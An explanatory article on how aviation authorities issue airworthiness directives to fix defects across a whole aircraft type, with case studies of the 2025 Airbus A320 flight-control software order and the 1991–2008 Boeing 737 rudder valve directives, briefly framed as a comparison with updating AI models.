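# Airworthiness directives: how one fix reaches every aircraft of a type, and whether AI models allow the same

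## How a defect in one aircraft becomes an order to the whole fleet

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in all aircraft of one approved design. Directives also cover engines, propellers and appliances (equipment such as cabin seats and air data computers). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues them in the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union, and other aviation authorities elsewhere.

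A Boeing 717, a short-haul airliner, landed with its nose gear up because a part called the upper lock link assembly failed. The FAA's resulting order of November 2025, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), applies to every model 717-200, so even airlines that had never had trouble with their own nose gear must comply. An authority can apply what it learns from one aircraft to all the others because of how it approved them.

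### One approval, many aircraft

An authority approves an aircraft design once, and each aircraft of the type relies on that approval. The type design is the full description of the approved design. CustomsMobile's *§ 21.31*, a reprint of the American regulation, lists its main contents: the drawings and specifications that define the product; the information on dimensions, materials and processes that determines its structural strength; and the airworthiness limitations, a section of the maintenance instructions with compulsory inspections and replacement times. On a modern airliner, the type design also covers software. *21.A.31 Type design*, from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), also includes any other data that let an inspector judge the airworthiness of later products by comparison.

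The type certificate is the authority's approval of that design. Besides the drawings, it includes the operating limitations, a data sheet and the regulations with which the FAA has recorded compliance, according to CustomsMobile's reprint of *§ 21.41*. The applicant has to carry out its own inspections and tests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), these must establish, among other things, that the parts conform to the drawings and the materials to the specifications. A manufacturer that later changes the design can apply to amend the old certificate, and the result is a derivative design.

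Each aircraft then needs its own certificate. The American rules, in *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* of the eCFR (the online edition of the federal code), define an airworthiness approval as a document certifying that an aircraft "conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation". The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, likewise treats an aircraft that holds a certificate of airworthiness as conforming to its approved design.

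Conformity saves a lot of testing. The authority accepts a new airliner's wing because it matches the drawings of a wing that passed, so nobody has to bend every wing until it breaks. The same reasoning applies to defects. If the drawing calls for a bracket that is too weak, every aircraft that matches the drawing has a weak bracket, and the authority can be more certain of this when the factory's quality control is better.

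### The two-part test

The FAA may not issue a directive for every fault it hears of. Section 39.5, in eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, sets two conditions. The FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists in the product, and it must also find this condition "likely to exist or develop" in other products built to the same type design. ICAO's own definition of a directive, which SKYbrary's *Airworthiness Directive* reproduces, has the same two elements. (SKYbrary is an online reference work on aviation safety.)

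Suppose a mechanic finds a crack running from a bolt hole in a wing. Investigators trace it to the assembly line, where a worker drilled one hole in the wrong place and filled it badly. The aircraft is unsafe to fly. But the drawing puts the hole in the right place, and the other aircraft match the drawing, so there is no reason to expect the same crack in them. The case therefore meets only the first condition for a directive. Under the draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, which will replace the 2010 edition, staff correct such a fault by means other than a directive.

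Now suppose the hole is where the drawing puts it, and the crack grew because the metal around it is too thin for the load. Every wing of the type has the same thin metal, so the second condition is met even if no other aircraft has cracked yet. The rule covers problems that are likely to develop as well as those that already exist.

Many cases fall between these two. A factory or supplier can repeat a manufacturing error, leaving much of the fleet defective even though the design is sound. AeroXplorer's *EASA Mandates Airbus A320 Fuselage Inspections* (2025) reports that in December 2025 EASA ordered inspections of A320 family aircraft after the discovery of fuselage panels that did not meet their specification. Authorities can limit such an order to the affected aircraft, for instance by listing their serial numbers. Section 39.5 gives no figure for how probable "likely" has to be, so that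 is a matter of engineering judgement.

### From a report to an order

The process usually starts with a failure in service. Part 21 lists thirteen kinds of failure that a company holding a type certificate must report to the FAA, among them engine failures, fires caused by a faulty system, significant cracks or corrosion in the main structure, and the loss of more than one hydraulic or electrical power system. The company must report within 24 hours of determining that a reportable failure has occurred, with some allowance for weekends and holidays. That determination may be made well after the event, and the company need not report a failure that it attributes to improper maintenance or use, so whether and when the FAA receives a report depends a good deal on the company's own reading of the evidence.

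FAA engineers then decide whether the facts meet the two conditions. They may ask the manufacturer, the airlines or an owners' club which aircraft have the part and how it fails. The formal process begins once an aviation safety engineer, the engineer's manager and several other officials have signed a worksheet describing the problem. If aircraft already in service need correction, the eCFR requires the company that holds the production approval to send the FAA the data it needs to write the directive.

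By this time the manufacturer has often written a service bulletin, a document for operators that describes an inspection, a repair or a replacement part. Service bulletins are generally advisory, so an airline can put the work off. The FAA can make the work mandatory by incorporating the bulletin in a directive, with or without changes. If the two conflict, the operator must follow the directive.

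One might ask why the FAA should bother if the manufacturer reports that every operator has already done the work. The FAA manual rules this out as a reason for not acting. The unsafe design would remain an approved design, and nothing would guarantee that the modification stays on the aircraft. A mechanic could refit the old part ten years later and leave the aircraft in full agreement with its type design. For the same reason the FAA does not withdraw a directive merely because everyone has complied with it; the manual equates the directive with a change in the type design. (For aircraft that nobody has designed yet, authorities can amend the certification standards.)

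A directive is a federal regulation, so the FAA normally has to consult the public first. It publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and accepts comments for at least 30 days. The notice includes the estimated cost of labour and parts, both for one aircraft and for the whole US-registered fleet. FAA staff calculate this without counting any manufacturer's warranty. After the comment period, the FAA answers the comments and either issues a final rule, issues a revised proposal or withdraws the proposal.

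Consultation limits what the final order may contain. If the FAA proposed a modification to the tail wheel, it cannot add one to the main landing gear in the final rule without another round of comment, even if a commenter suggested it, because nobody else had the chance to object. Shortening the deadline also requires another round. Some comments concern the form of the order more than its engineering. In a December 2025 rule about a helicopter whose upper tail fin might separate in flight, the FAA (2025) responded to one individual's complaint that an American order built on EASA's text, with exceptions, was confusing. The complaint is reasonable, since the operator has to read several documents together to learn what the law requires.

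The FAA has two faster routes for defects that cannot wait for the usual process. If the danger is immediate but there is time to publish the order in the Federal Register, the agency can adopt a rule at once and take comments afterwards. If there is no time to publish first, it issues an emergency directive, which staff email or post to the affected owners and operators within 24 hours of receiving the signed version. Until the directive appears in the Federal Register, it binds only those who have received it, not those who have only heard about it.

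The FAA must then publish the emergency text within 30 days, unless it replaces the directive immediately. The wording must stay the same apart from small corrections and standard additions. Otherwise, two groups of operators would be under different orders for the same defect.

### How long an operator has, and what ends the duty

The FAA sets deadlines in its directives using a threshold and a grace period. The threshold is the point in an aircraft's life by which the operator must act. If cracks have appeared at 10,000 landings, for example, engineers may require the first inspection before 5,000. Aircraft already past the threshold when the directive takes effect get a grace period, because requiring immediate action would ground them. In setting the grace period, the FAA considers the urgency of the defect, the supply of parts and the airlines' normal maintenance schedules, but in some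 cases it accepts that aircraft will have to stop flying.

Typical wording sets the deadline at 5,000 total flight hours or 300 flight hours after the directive takes effect, whichever comes later. An aircraft with 1,000 hours on that date has 4,000 left, while one with 4,900 must comply by 5,200 and one with 7,000 by 7,300. The unit depends on how the defect develops. Landings or flights suit fatigue caused by pressurising the cabin or loading the landing gear, and calendar months suit corrosion, which continues while an aircraft is parked.

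The first order is often a stopgap. It may require repeated inspections, each after a set number of flights, because no permanent repair exists yet or because the industry needs longer to complete the repair than the emergency allows. The permanent repair or redesign that ends these inspections is called terminating action. The FAA must decide separately for each required action whether there is time for public comment. If the permanent repair can wait that long, the FAA cannot require it in an urgent order and must propose it in the normal way, though it can offer the repair as an option in the meantime.

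An operator may therefore receive one order to inspect for cracks and a later one to install the part that prevents them. FAA policy is to warn operators in an interim directive that further rules may follow, but it does not require a follow-up if later data do not support one.

Some directives require operators to report what their inspections find, so that engineers can learn how common the defect is and what causes it. The FAA expects about 25 such directives a year. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice on the paperwork involved, it roughly estimates that each will affect an average of about 1,120 owners or operators, for a total of 28,000 reports a year. Because the aircraft share a design, more than a thousand owners can examine the same part for a single directive and send in comparable results.

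Repairs and modifications make aircraft of the same type differ over time. A directive still applies to all of them, even if an owner has altered the area it covers. If an alteration makes the instructions impossible to follow, for example because a reinforcing plate covers the spot to be inspected, the owner must apply for an alternative method of compliance. Anyone may propose an alternative method or a different deadline, provided that it gives an acceptable level of safety, but the owner may use it only after the responsible FAA manager has approved it. The application should explain how the owner will address the unsafe condition, unless the owner can show that the alteration removed it.

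A directive can also turn out to be incomplete. The FAA then supersedes it, deleting the old directive and issuing one with a new number, for example to cover more aircraft, shorten the deadline or make a repair compulsory. A 2024 directive required operators of the Leonardo AW169 helicopter to replace certain aft floats or deactivate the emergency flotation system. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Leonardo S.p.a. Helicopters* (2025) superseded it after the agency concluded that more replacements were necessary. A directive can be replaced quickly. EASA's public list shows that emergency directive 225 of 2025, dated 16 October, has already been replaced by number 230. Operators have to track these changes, because work done under the first directive does not always satisfy the second.

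### Orders across borders

Airlines fly aircraft built in other countries, so a directive that applied only in the country that issued it would miss much of the fleet. International rules divide the work between two states. The state of design, which for a Boeing is the United States, has authority over the organisation responsible for the design and its continued airworthiness. The state of registry is the country where the individual aircraft is registered. According to a working paper submitted to ICAO, operation reveals unsafe conditions not anticipated in the original manuals, the state of design usually issues the order to correct them, and the state of registry cannot do its job without access to that order.

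Directives reach aircraft registered in other countries through Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard on airworthiness. The FAA sends all applicable directives to each ICAO member state that has notified it of an American-built aircraft on its register. The receiving state must either adopt the information directly or assess it and take appropriate action, according to the training company Sofema Online's paraphrase in *ICAO Annex 8 State Responsibilities Related to Design & Production*.

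According to SKYbrary, EASA automatically endorses the directives of a foreign state of design, unless it has issued a different one of its own before the foreign directive takes effect. Its list for October 2025 therefore includes an American directive for a helicopter and a Brazilian one for a fuel valve alongside EASA's own. The national authority that keeps the aircraft register still has to get each directive to the owners.

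For aircraft designed abroad, the FAA writes its own directive based on the foreign one. In October 2024 EASA issued an emergency directive about excessive play in a bearing of a helicopter's rotor mechanism. The FAA's corresponding directive, which required a one-time measurement, appeared in the Federal Register about ten weeks later, on 2 January 2025 (FAA, 2026). The FAA can also act first if it sees a danger in a foreign design and the state of design has issued nothing. To do so, it must tell the foreign authority early in the investigation, discuss the corrective action with it, and explain in the directive why it acted alone.

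Airworthiness directives are routine. EASA's annual activity report, *CAAR 2024*, lists 296 directives issued that year, counting revisions and corrections, along with 20 emergency directives and 153 foreign directives that EASA adopted. For the United States, the serial numbers that the FAA gives to amendments of Part 39 allow a rough count. The helicopter order of 2 January 2025 was number 22915, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), which appeared on 5 January 2026, was number 23223, a difference of 308 in about a year. The count is rough because the FAA also gives such a number to the withdrawal of an old directive.

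Whoever operates an aircraft is legally responsible for complying with the directives that apply to it. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a person who operates a product that does not meet an applicable directive breaks the law each time they operate it, so an airline that misses a deadline and flies the aircraft six times a day commits six violations a day. European law also forbids anyone to operate an aircraft that does not comply with the applicable directives, unless the authorities have agreed to an exception. If the deadline passes while the aircraft is far from a hangar, the FAA can permit a flight to a place where mechanics can do the work. It can attach conditions to the flight, or refuse it if it judges that the aircraft cannot make the trip safely.

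### The question for AI models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. The developer sets the weights by training the model, first broadly on large amounts of data (pretraining) and then to shape its conduct (post-training). Eventually the developer replaces the model with a successor, which is either newly pretrained or trained further from the same base. Retirement is the date after which the developer no longer serves the old model. Aviation became safe partly by correcting whole fleets after failures, and the question is whether AI developers can do the same.

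## The Airbus A320 flight-control software order of 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but when an airliner pitches down at cruising speed, the floor drops away from anyone not strapped in, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. These figures come from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that reproduces the records of the American accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The pilots diverted to Tampa, where 15 people went to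 hospital.

In a report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, JetBlue attributed the upset to a fault in one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) and said it had replaced the unit. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that the aircraft was back in service by 5 November. At that point, the problem appeared to be limited to a broken part in one aircraft.

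### How wrong data can move the elevators

On an A320, the pilots' sidesticks and the autopilot send electrical signals to a group of computers, which calculate how far to move the control surfaces. The elevators, on the tail, raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons, on the wings, roll the aircraft. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) describes how two ELACs and three spoiler elevator computers share this job. They continually check one another's calculations, and the system should ignore a computer whose command differs from the others'.

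An ELAC stores numbers as strings of bits, each a 0 or a 1. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter (SCSC, 2026) describes how a high-energy particle that strikes a memory cell or a processor can flip one of these bits, an error engineers call a single-event upset. Suppose, for example, that the computer holds the number 2 in six bits, as 000010. If a particle flips the first bit, the number becomes 100010, which is 34. Nothing in the new number shows that it is wrong, so a program that uses it to calculate an elevator position will do the arithmetic correctly but move the elevators to the wrong position.

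Programmers can guard against this by storing three copies of a critical number and comparing them, or by adding check bits that no longer agree with the number after a flip. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list discussion, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, points out that the FAA and EASA have long required aircraft systems to cope with such upsets. On flight 1230, a wrong command got past the defences for a few seconds. According to the BEA's preliminary notice, the movement probably happened when one ELAC took over from the other. That would fit a faulty computer giving up control, but the notice does not describe the sequence.

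### The orders of 28 November

Airbus analysed the event and found a weakness in one version of the computer, the ELAC B, when it runs the L104 software standard. *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), Airbus' urgent message to airlines, states that no earlier ELAC B software has the weakness, and neither does any software for the other version, the ELAC E. Airbus wrote that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without command and overload the aircraft's structure.

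This meant the fault was a design defect rather than a single broken part. Every ELAC B with L104 runs an identical program, so an engineer can apply a finding from one aircraft to the others with more confidence than for wings, which differ slightly even when built from the same drawing.

Airbus signed the message shortly after 17:00 Toulouse time on Friday, 28 November. It told airlines to do the work before the next flight and said EASA might ground any aircraft that missed the deadline. EASA issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) the same day, without the usual consultation. The directive took effect at 23:59 UTC on Saturday, nearly 32 hours after Airbus had signed. From then on, an airline could not fly an affected aircraft until mechanics had replaced or modified the computers, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics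 could do the work. The directive also forbade airlines to reinstall L104 afterwards, or to alter an unaffected aircraft so that it became affected.

The FAA found that the defect met its two-part test and issued its own emergency directive on the same Friday, largely adopting EASA's text. The version published later required the work before further flight. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the airlines' deadline as 12:01 a.m. on Sunday, 30 November. That was Thanksgiving weekend, one of the busiest of the year for American airlines.

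Both directives were based on one event and a preliminary analysis, and they describe the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. The FAA justified skipping public comment by citing the worst case, in which the aircraft could no longer fly and land safely. It estimated that the fix would take three hours of labour, or $255 per aircraft, but had no figure for the cost of parts.

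### Reloading the old software or changing the computer

The remedy was to go back to an earlier software standard, L103+. L103+ had already been in service, so Airbus could order it at once and leave other solutions for later, which saved most of the time that a redesign takes. Restoring an earlier version is a common fix for faulty software, including AI models.

The work depended on the aircraft's equipment. On aircraft that could load software into their ELAC Bs through an onboard data-loading system, mechanics checked the part numbers, opened a circuit breaker, loaded L103+ into the first computer, confirmed that the new number appeared, and repeated the procedure for the second. On aircraft that had no loading system, or whose computers could not accept software from one, mechanics replaced both computers with units that already contained L103+. Press reports called this a hardware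 fix, which fairly describes the work, but the replacement computers were of an existing design and ran the same older software as the rest of the fleet.

Airbus allowed three hours of labour per aircraft. Updating the software took about two hours, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *Planes grounded as extreme solar radiation hits essential flight controls*. Replacing the computers also required enough units with the right software. About 1,000 older aircraft could not have the simple update, according to Kammel and Philip (2025) in *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident*.

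About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, more than half of the A320 family in service. On 1 December, 32 days after the JetBlue event, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed the modification. The figure of 6,000 was probably an overestimate. ch-aviation (2025), an airline news and data service, reported that American Airlines first counted about 340 affected aircraft, then 209 after Airbus clarified its instructions. Older A320s with L104 were affected only if they also had the upturned wingtips called sharklets or a particular setting of the function that relieves loads on the wing. The FAA's directive covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might need work. At Turkish Airlines the total was eight out of 177. To tell whether an aircraft was safe to fly, an airline therefore had to know its software standard and wing equipment as well as its type.

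The disruption varied between airlines. Avianca, a Colombian airline, stopped selling tickets until 8 December. *When solar radiation grounds our planes*, by Australia's nuclear science agency ANSTO, reports that Jetstar cancelled around 90 flights in Australia, disrupting the plans of more than 15,000 passengers. IndiGo in India had about 200 affected aircraft and updated nearly all of them by Saturday morning without cancelling a flight. British Airways and easyJet also did their updates overnight with little trouble. The update takes two or three hours, so airlines can do it overnight if the mechanics and computers are where they are needed.

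### What the 2026 directive changed

The emergency directive recognised only one serviceable standard, L103+, so installing any corrected successor to L104 that Airbus produced would not by itself have counted as compliance. EASA proposed a revised text in April 2026, in its *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026), and took comments for two weeks. The final version, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), appeared on 8 July and took effect on 22 July.

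It keeps the original duties and the ban on L104, but it lets airlines install any later ELAC that Airbus's instructions allow for the aircraft, provided that it is not an affected one. It identifies the affected computers by part number, and it accepts the service bulletins that Airbus wrote in December 2025 as a way of complying. Airlines also had seven days from the effective date to amend the flight manuals of the affected aircraft. (The list of references dates one Airbus document 2 December 2026, nearly five months after the directive itself. The same slip is in the April proposal, so it survived the consultation.)

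### A fault that came with an improvement

In its notice about the new directive, EASA attributes the problem to "a susceptibility introduced by a software update". A type design includes software, so the update changed the design. The JetBlue aircraft dates from 2005, but its years in service before the update provided little evidence about faults in the changed design.

Airbus meant the L104 update to make the aircraft safer. Its list of modifications links the update to a programme called Safety Beyond Standard. An article by FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, describes L104 as designed to protect against in-flight loss of control. Airlines presumably gave up that protection, at least for a time, when they went back to L103+.

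Neither Airbus's message to airlines nor EASA's directives explain why L104 was susceptible when the earlier software was not. Software cannot change how many particles strike a chip, but Mathew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, told Astronomy that the older version presumably keeps the resulting glitch from becoming serious. One contributor to the mailing list guessed that L104 added new functions and left the critical data behind them unprotected. Another noted that a new conditional instruction (if this is true, do that) could in theory be more sensitive to a flipped bit than anything in the previous version. Either would explain why reverting to the earlier software helps, but these are guesses by outsiders without access to the code.

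### Doubts about the radiation

In its press statement of 28 November, Airbus (2025) said its analysis had found that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. However, the Sun was quiet on 30 October. Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer of the Surrey Space Centre, in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), called the wording "somewhat puzzling", since the aircraft would have met only the normal radiation for its altitude. The satellite data in Aviation's Week in Charts' *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* (2025) support this. That newsletter is by a self-described newcomer to the subject, and its statement that the pilots took manual control conflicts with EASA's that the autopilot stayed engaged, but the specialists reached the same conclusion about the radiation level.

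A strong solar event arrived on 11 November, more than two weeks before the order to remove L104. In Surrey's model, radiation at cruising altitude briefly reached almost ten times its normal level. Aviation's Week in Charts reported no known case of an aircraft pitching down during the event. L104 could still be at fault, because a flipped bit does harm only in the wrong place at the wrong moment, which is rare. In 2008 an Airbus A330 on Qantas flight 72 pitched down violently after a different unit supplied false data. Investigators considered a particle strike but never established the cause, and according to Astronomy it was the only such incident in over 28 million flight hours with that software. Still, the absence of known upsets during a real solar storm casts some doubt on an explanation that depends on intense radiation on a quiet day.

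Dyer thinks a cosmic ray is more likely, and Owens considers it possible. Cosmic rays come from outside the solar system and reach the Earth all the time, in smaller numbers than the particles from a solar storm. If one caused the fault, Airbus described the mechanism correctly but named the wrong source, and the old software would protect against both. Dyer told Space.com, in *Struck by a cosmic ray*, that radiation from the Sun can rise to a thousand times the level of cosmic rays, enough to cause problems on many aircraft at once. On that view, the fleet needed the change whatever happened on flight 1230.

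Neither the NTSB's published account nor the directives mention radiation. The account says only that Airbus identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. Thales, the French company that developed the computers, examined them with NTSB investigators present, and the investigators sent other components from the aircraft to the companies that made them. The German accident investigation bureau joined later, with Northrop Grumman LITEF as its technical adviser. The account lists the investigation as still open. If investigators find that another component sent bad data to the ELAC, the return to L103+ may have fixed only part of the problem.

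## The Boeing 737 rudder valve, 1991 to 2008

Airbus linked the A320 upset to one software standard within a month, but identifying the fault in the Boeing 737's rudder took two crashes, a near-crash and a discovery during a ground check, over more than five years. The rudder is the hinged surface at the back of the vertical tail that swings the nose left or right. The 737 needs a powerful one because its engines are under the wings, so losing an engine on take-off would pull the nose hard to one side.

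### One valve for two hydraulic systems

The pilots' pedals pull cables that lead to the main power control unit, a hydraulic piston in the tail that can push the rudder with about 6,000 pounds of force. Two hydraulic systems supply the unit, so the rudder still works if one fails, and a standby unit can take over if both do. An automatic device called the yaw damper feeds small corrections into the main unit to smooth the ride.

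Both hydraulic systems ran through a single servo valve. The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427, Boeing 737-300, N513AU* (1999) describes a primary slide that moved inside a hollow secondary slide, which moved inside a fixed housing. Their grooves and openings lined up to send fluid to one side of the piston or the other. A gentle command moved only the primary slide, while a fast one moved both and doubled the rudder's top speed from 33 to 66 degrees per second. The gaps between the parts were four or five thousandths of a millimetre, so the manufacturer, Parker Hannifin, had to keep each valve's parts together as a matched set.

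The two slides were also meant to compensate for each other if one jammed. If the secondary slide stuck in a position that would move the rudder left, a pilot pressing the right pedal would move the primary slide the other way, and the two flows would cancel out.

This fails if the pilot presses faster than the piston can follow. The linkage inside the unit then bends a little, and the primary slide travels past its intended stop until its grooves meet the wrong openings. Fluid flows to the wrong side of the piston, and the rudder swings left while the pilot is pressing the right pedal. According to the FAA's *Boeing Model 737-3B7*, an account of the 1994 crash and its consequences, the pedals move with the rudder, so the right pedal pushes back against the pilot's foot. This feels like a jam, and the natural response is to keep pushing, which keeps the rudder reversed.

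### Three events

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a 737-200, was turning towards the runway at Colorado Springs when it rolled right and dived into the ground, killing all 25 people on board. Pilots had twice reported in the previous week that the aircraft's rudder moved by itself, and mechanics had replaced parts connected with the yaw damper. The wind was also strong and gusty that day, and the nearby mountains can produce rotors, which are tubes of spinning air. The flight recorder had stored only five kinds of data, and fire had damaged the control unit too badly for a working test. In December 1992 the NTSB concluded that it could not explain the crash. It named a control malfunction and a severe rotor as the most likely causes, although simulations suggested that a rotor would make the aircraft extremely hard to control only if it spun about ten times as fast as the typical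 one estimated for that day.

By then investigators knew that the valve could reverse. A ground check of a United 737 in July 1992 had shown that if the primary slide stuck to the secondary and pushed it to its internal stop, some valves would move the rudder the wrong way. This happened only in valves where small manufacturing differences, each within limits, combined to allow it. Investigators found that the dimensions of the valve from flight 585 ruled out this kind of reversal.

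USAir flight 427, a 737-300, was approaching Pittsburgh in clear weather on 8 September 1994 when it flew into the wake of a Boeing 727 about four miles ahead. The 737 rolled left, kept rolling, and hit the ground 28 seconds later. All 132 people on board died. Investigators had test pilots fly a 737 through the wake of a 727 about 150 times to find out whether the wake alone could have caused the crash. The pilots called the encounters routine. However, a wake could have prompted the crew to press the right pedal quickly.

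Further flight tests showed why the crew could not hold the aircraft level. The ailerons and spoilers on the wings, at flight 427's flap setting, could not fully counter the roll from a fully deflected rudder at or below 187 knots, which engineers called the crossover speed. Flight 427 was flying at 190 knots when the upset began, and it slowed to 186. The crew also pulled the control column fully back, which stalled the aircraft. When the FAA approved the 737 in the 1960s, everyone involved had assumed that the wing controls could always overcome the rudder.

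This time the control unit had survived well enough for investigators to test it. The recorder had stored only 11 kinds of data, according to a 1999 NTSB news release, so they had to work out the rudder's movement from the aircraft's motion.

The pilots survived the third event and could describe it. On 9 June 1996, Eastwind Airlines flight 517, a 737-200 with 53 people on board, was descending towards Richmond, Virginia, at about 250 knots when it swung and rolled to the right. The captain was flying by hand. He pushed hard on the left rudder pedal and found it stiff and unresponsive. The aircraft was well above the crossover speed, so the wing controls could keep it under control. The crew switched off the yaw damper as part of the emergency checklist, the upset stopped several seconds later, and they landed safely.

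Investigators could now interview a pilot and examine an undamaged valve, which Parker had assembled and tested only eight weeks earlier. They took the captain on test flights, where he recognised the motion but said the rudder had felt stiffer in the real event. The Eastwind aircraft's yaw damper was set wrongly, so it could push the rudder 4.5 degrees to the right instead of 3, and worn wiring could have triggered such a push. But analysis of the recorder data put the rudder at 6 degrees or more, further than the yaw damper could move it even with the wrong setting.

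### Making the valve reverse

On the advice of an independent panel, the NTSB tested how temperature changes affected the control unit. In August and October 1996, investigators cooled the unit from flight 427 to about -40°C and injected hydraulic fluid at 77°C. In the first test, the input lever stuck for about five seconds at the end of the fourth command to the left, and it stuck or moved slowly when they repeated the test. A new unit worked normally under the same conditions.

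Nobody present saw the piston reverse, but the fluid measurements suggested that the secondary slide had briefly jammed against the housing and the primary slide had travelled too far. Boeing's engineers studied these data, then jammed a slide on purpose and demonstrated the reversal.

In November 1996 the NTSB did the same with three units: a new one, the one from USAir flight 427 and the one from Eastwind flight 517. All three worked normally with slow commands. When commands were faster than the piston could follow, each would stall or reverse if the slide was jammed far enough from its central position. In the direction that commands left rudder, the jam had to be at 38 percent of the slide's full travel in the new unit, 17 percent in the Eastwind unit and 12 percent in the USAir unit. For right rudder the figures were 54, 30 and 41 percent, in the same order. The two units from the upsets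 were thus easier to reverse than the new one in both directions, though the comparison is weak because only one new unit was tested.

These tests also led the NTSB to reconsider the 1991 crash of flight 585. The dimensions of that plane's valve ruled out the kind of reversal investigators knew about in 1992, but the new kind depended on a different jam and on bending in the linkage. The NTSB reexamined the recordings from Colorado Springs, ran new simulations, and eventually attributed that crash to a rudder reversal too.

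### What Boeing disputed

All parties agreed that the rudder of flight 427 had gone fully to the left, but they disagreed about why. The NTSB thought a rudder reversal best fitted the voice recording, the simulations and the pilots' behaviour. A pilot could have pressed the wrong pedal, but in findings published by the FAA (2022), the NTSB rejected the idea that the crew held full left rudder for more than 20 seconds until impact.

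Boeing replied that the slide had no plausible way to jam. According to the FAA, the company considered two possible causes, a metal chip in the fluid and expansion from heat. In laboratory tests, chips that the valve cut through left marks on the slide, and the valve from flight 427 had none. Boeing also said that the temperature conditions in the laboratory test that produced the jam were 11 times as severe as any the unit could meet in flight. Measurements on a normal flight in December 1996 support the company on this point. The fluid entering the unit stayed within about 7°C of the temperature of the valve housing, while the difference in the test reached 100°C. The flight 427 unit also worked normally when investigators simulated an overheating hydraulic pump, a fault that might occur in service.

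In a submission excerpted in AVweb's *USAir 427*, the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, countered that some jams of the secondary slide leave no marks. The NTSB's own tests support this, since engineers found no damage when they took apart the valve that had jammed in the cold chamber. The clean surface is therefore evidence against a jam caused by a chip, but it is weak evidence about whether heat caused one. The flight temperatures are evidence against heat. Nobody has shown how the slide could have jammed on flight 427, and the NTSB's statement of probable cause calls a reversal only "most likely". The FAA told the NTSB that it could not rule out the proposed failures but saw no conclusive evidence that any of them had happened.

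### From inspections to a new rudder system

The FAA could act without settling the cause of the crash because, under its two-part test, a valve that can reverse may be unsafe whether or not it reversed on that flight. The main directives are listed below with their Federal Register publication dates.

| Date | Directive | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 94-01-07 | Test the main control unit for internal leaks every 750 flight hours until a new unit is in place |
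| April 1995 | 95-06-53 | Check control units against a list of suspect ones, and replace or test those on it |
| November 1996 | 96-23-51 | Test the control unit every 250 flight hours until a new unit is in place |
| January 1997 | 96-26-07 | Add crew procedures for a jammed control or an uncommanded yaw or roll to the flight manual |
| June 1997 | 97-14-03 | On the older models (-100 to -500), install a device that limits rudder travel and a new yaw damper |
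| June 1997 | 97-14-04 | On the same models, replace the control unit with a new one and repeat leak tests |
| May 1999 | 99-11-05 | Test the secondary slide repeatedly, after reports of cracks |
| November 2000 | 2000-22-02 R1 | Simplify the crew procedure |
| October 2002 | 2002-20-07 | Install a new rudder control system within six years |
| February 2007 | 2007-03-07 | Keep the new system and add repeated tests on certain aircraft |

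Other orders in these years dealt with an incorrect bolt, a sticking trim switch and a worn bearing in the standby unit.

The new control units of 1997 contained a servo valve redesigned to remove what the NTSB regarded as the most likely cause of the accidents, but slides of the new design fractured. In May 1999, on the NTSB's recommendation, the FAA also set up an independent board of engineers to look for every failure that could move the rudder without a command. After 14 months the board confirmed that the rudder systems of all 737 models could still fail in this way, in some cases because of a single jam. In its final rule, published in the Federal Register (2002), the FAA conceded that the crew procedure would not prevent an accident if the rudder failed during take-off or landing.

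The October 2002 directive therefore required operators to replace the whole rudder control system. The new main control unit has two separate servo valves with separate linkages, and the pilot can override a jam in either valve or in the standby unit. A monitor detects a single jam and warns the crew. The NTSB objected that true redundancy would seem to need two fully independent control units. The FAA replied that the new assembly was equivalent to two units in tandem.

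Boeing agreed to build the system but denied that the old one was unsafe, citing 116 million flight hours and one of the lowest accident rates in its class. Another commenter argued that nobody had reported an uncommanded rudder movement since airlines carried out the two directives of June 1997, and that 361 tests of the secondary slide had found nothing wrong. This was good evidence that the interim measures had reduced the risk, but five years without an incident are less informative about a failure so rare that it had caused perhaps two crashes in the type's history. The FAA held that the failure modes remained, but it took the recent record into account when it extended the deadline from the proposed five years to six.

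About 4,500 aircraft worldwide needed the change, 2,000 of them registered in the United States. The FAA estimated that each aircraft would need 700 hours of labour at $60 an hour ($42,000) and $140,000 in parts, for a total of $182,000 per aircraft and $364 million for the American fleet. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing supplied the hardware free, so airlines probably paid much less.

Supply limited the work more than money did. One commenter quoted a Boeing projection of at most 100 control units a month, of which about 75 would be available for aircraft already in service. At that rate, equipping 3,300 aircraft would take 44 months. Boeing also wanted to start slowly so it could correct any problems that appeared in the first installations.

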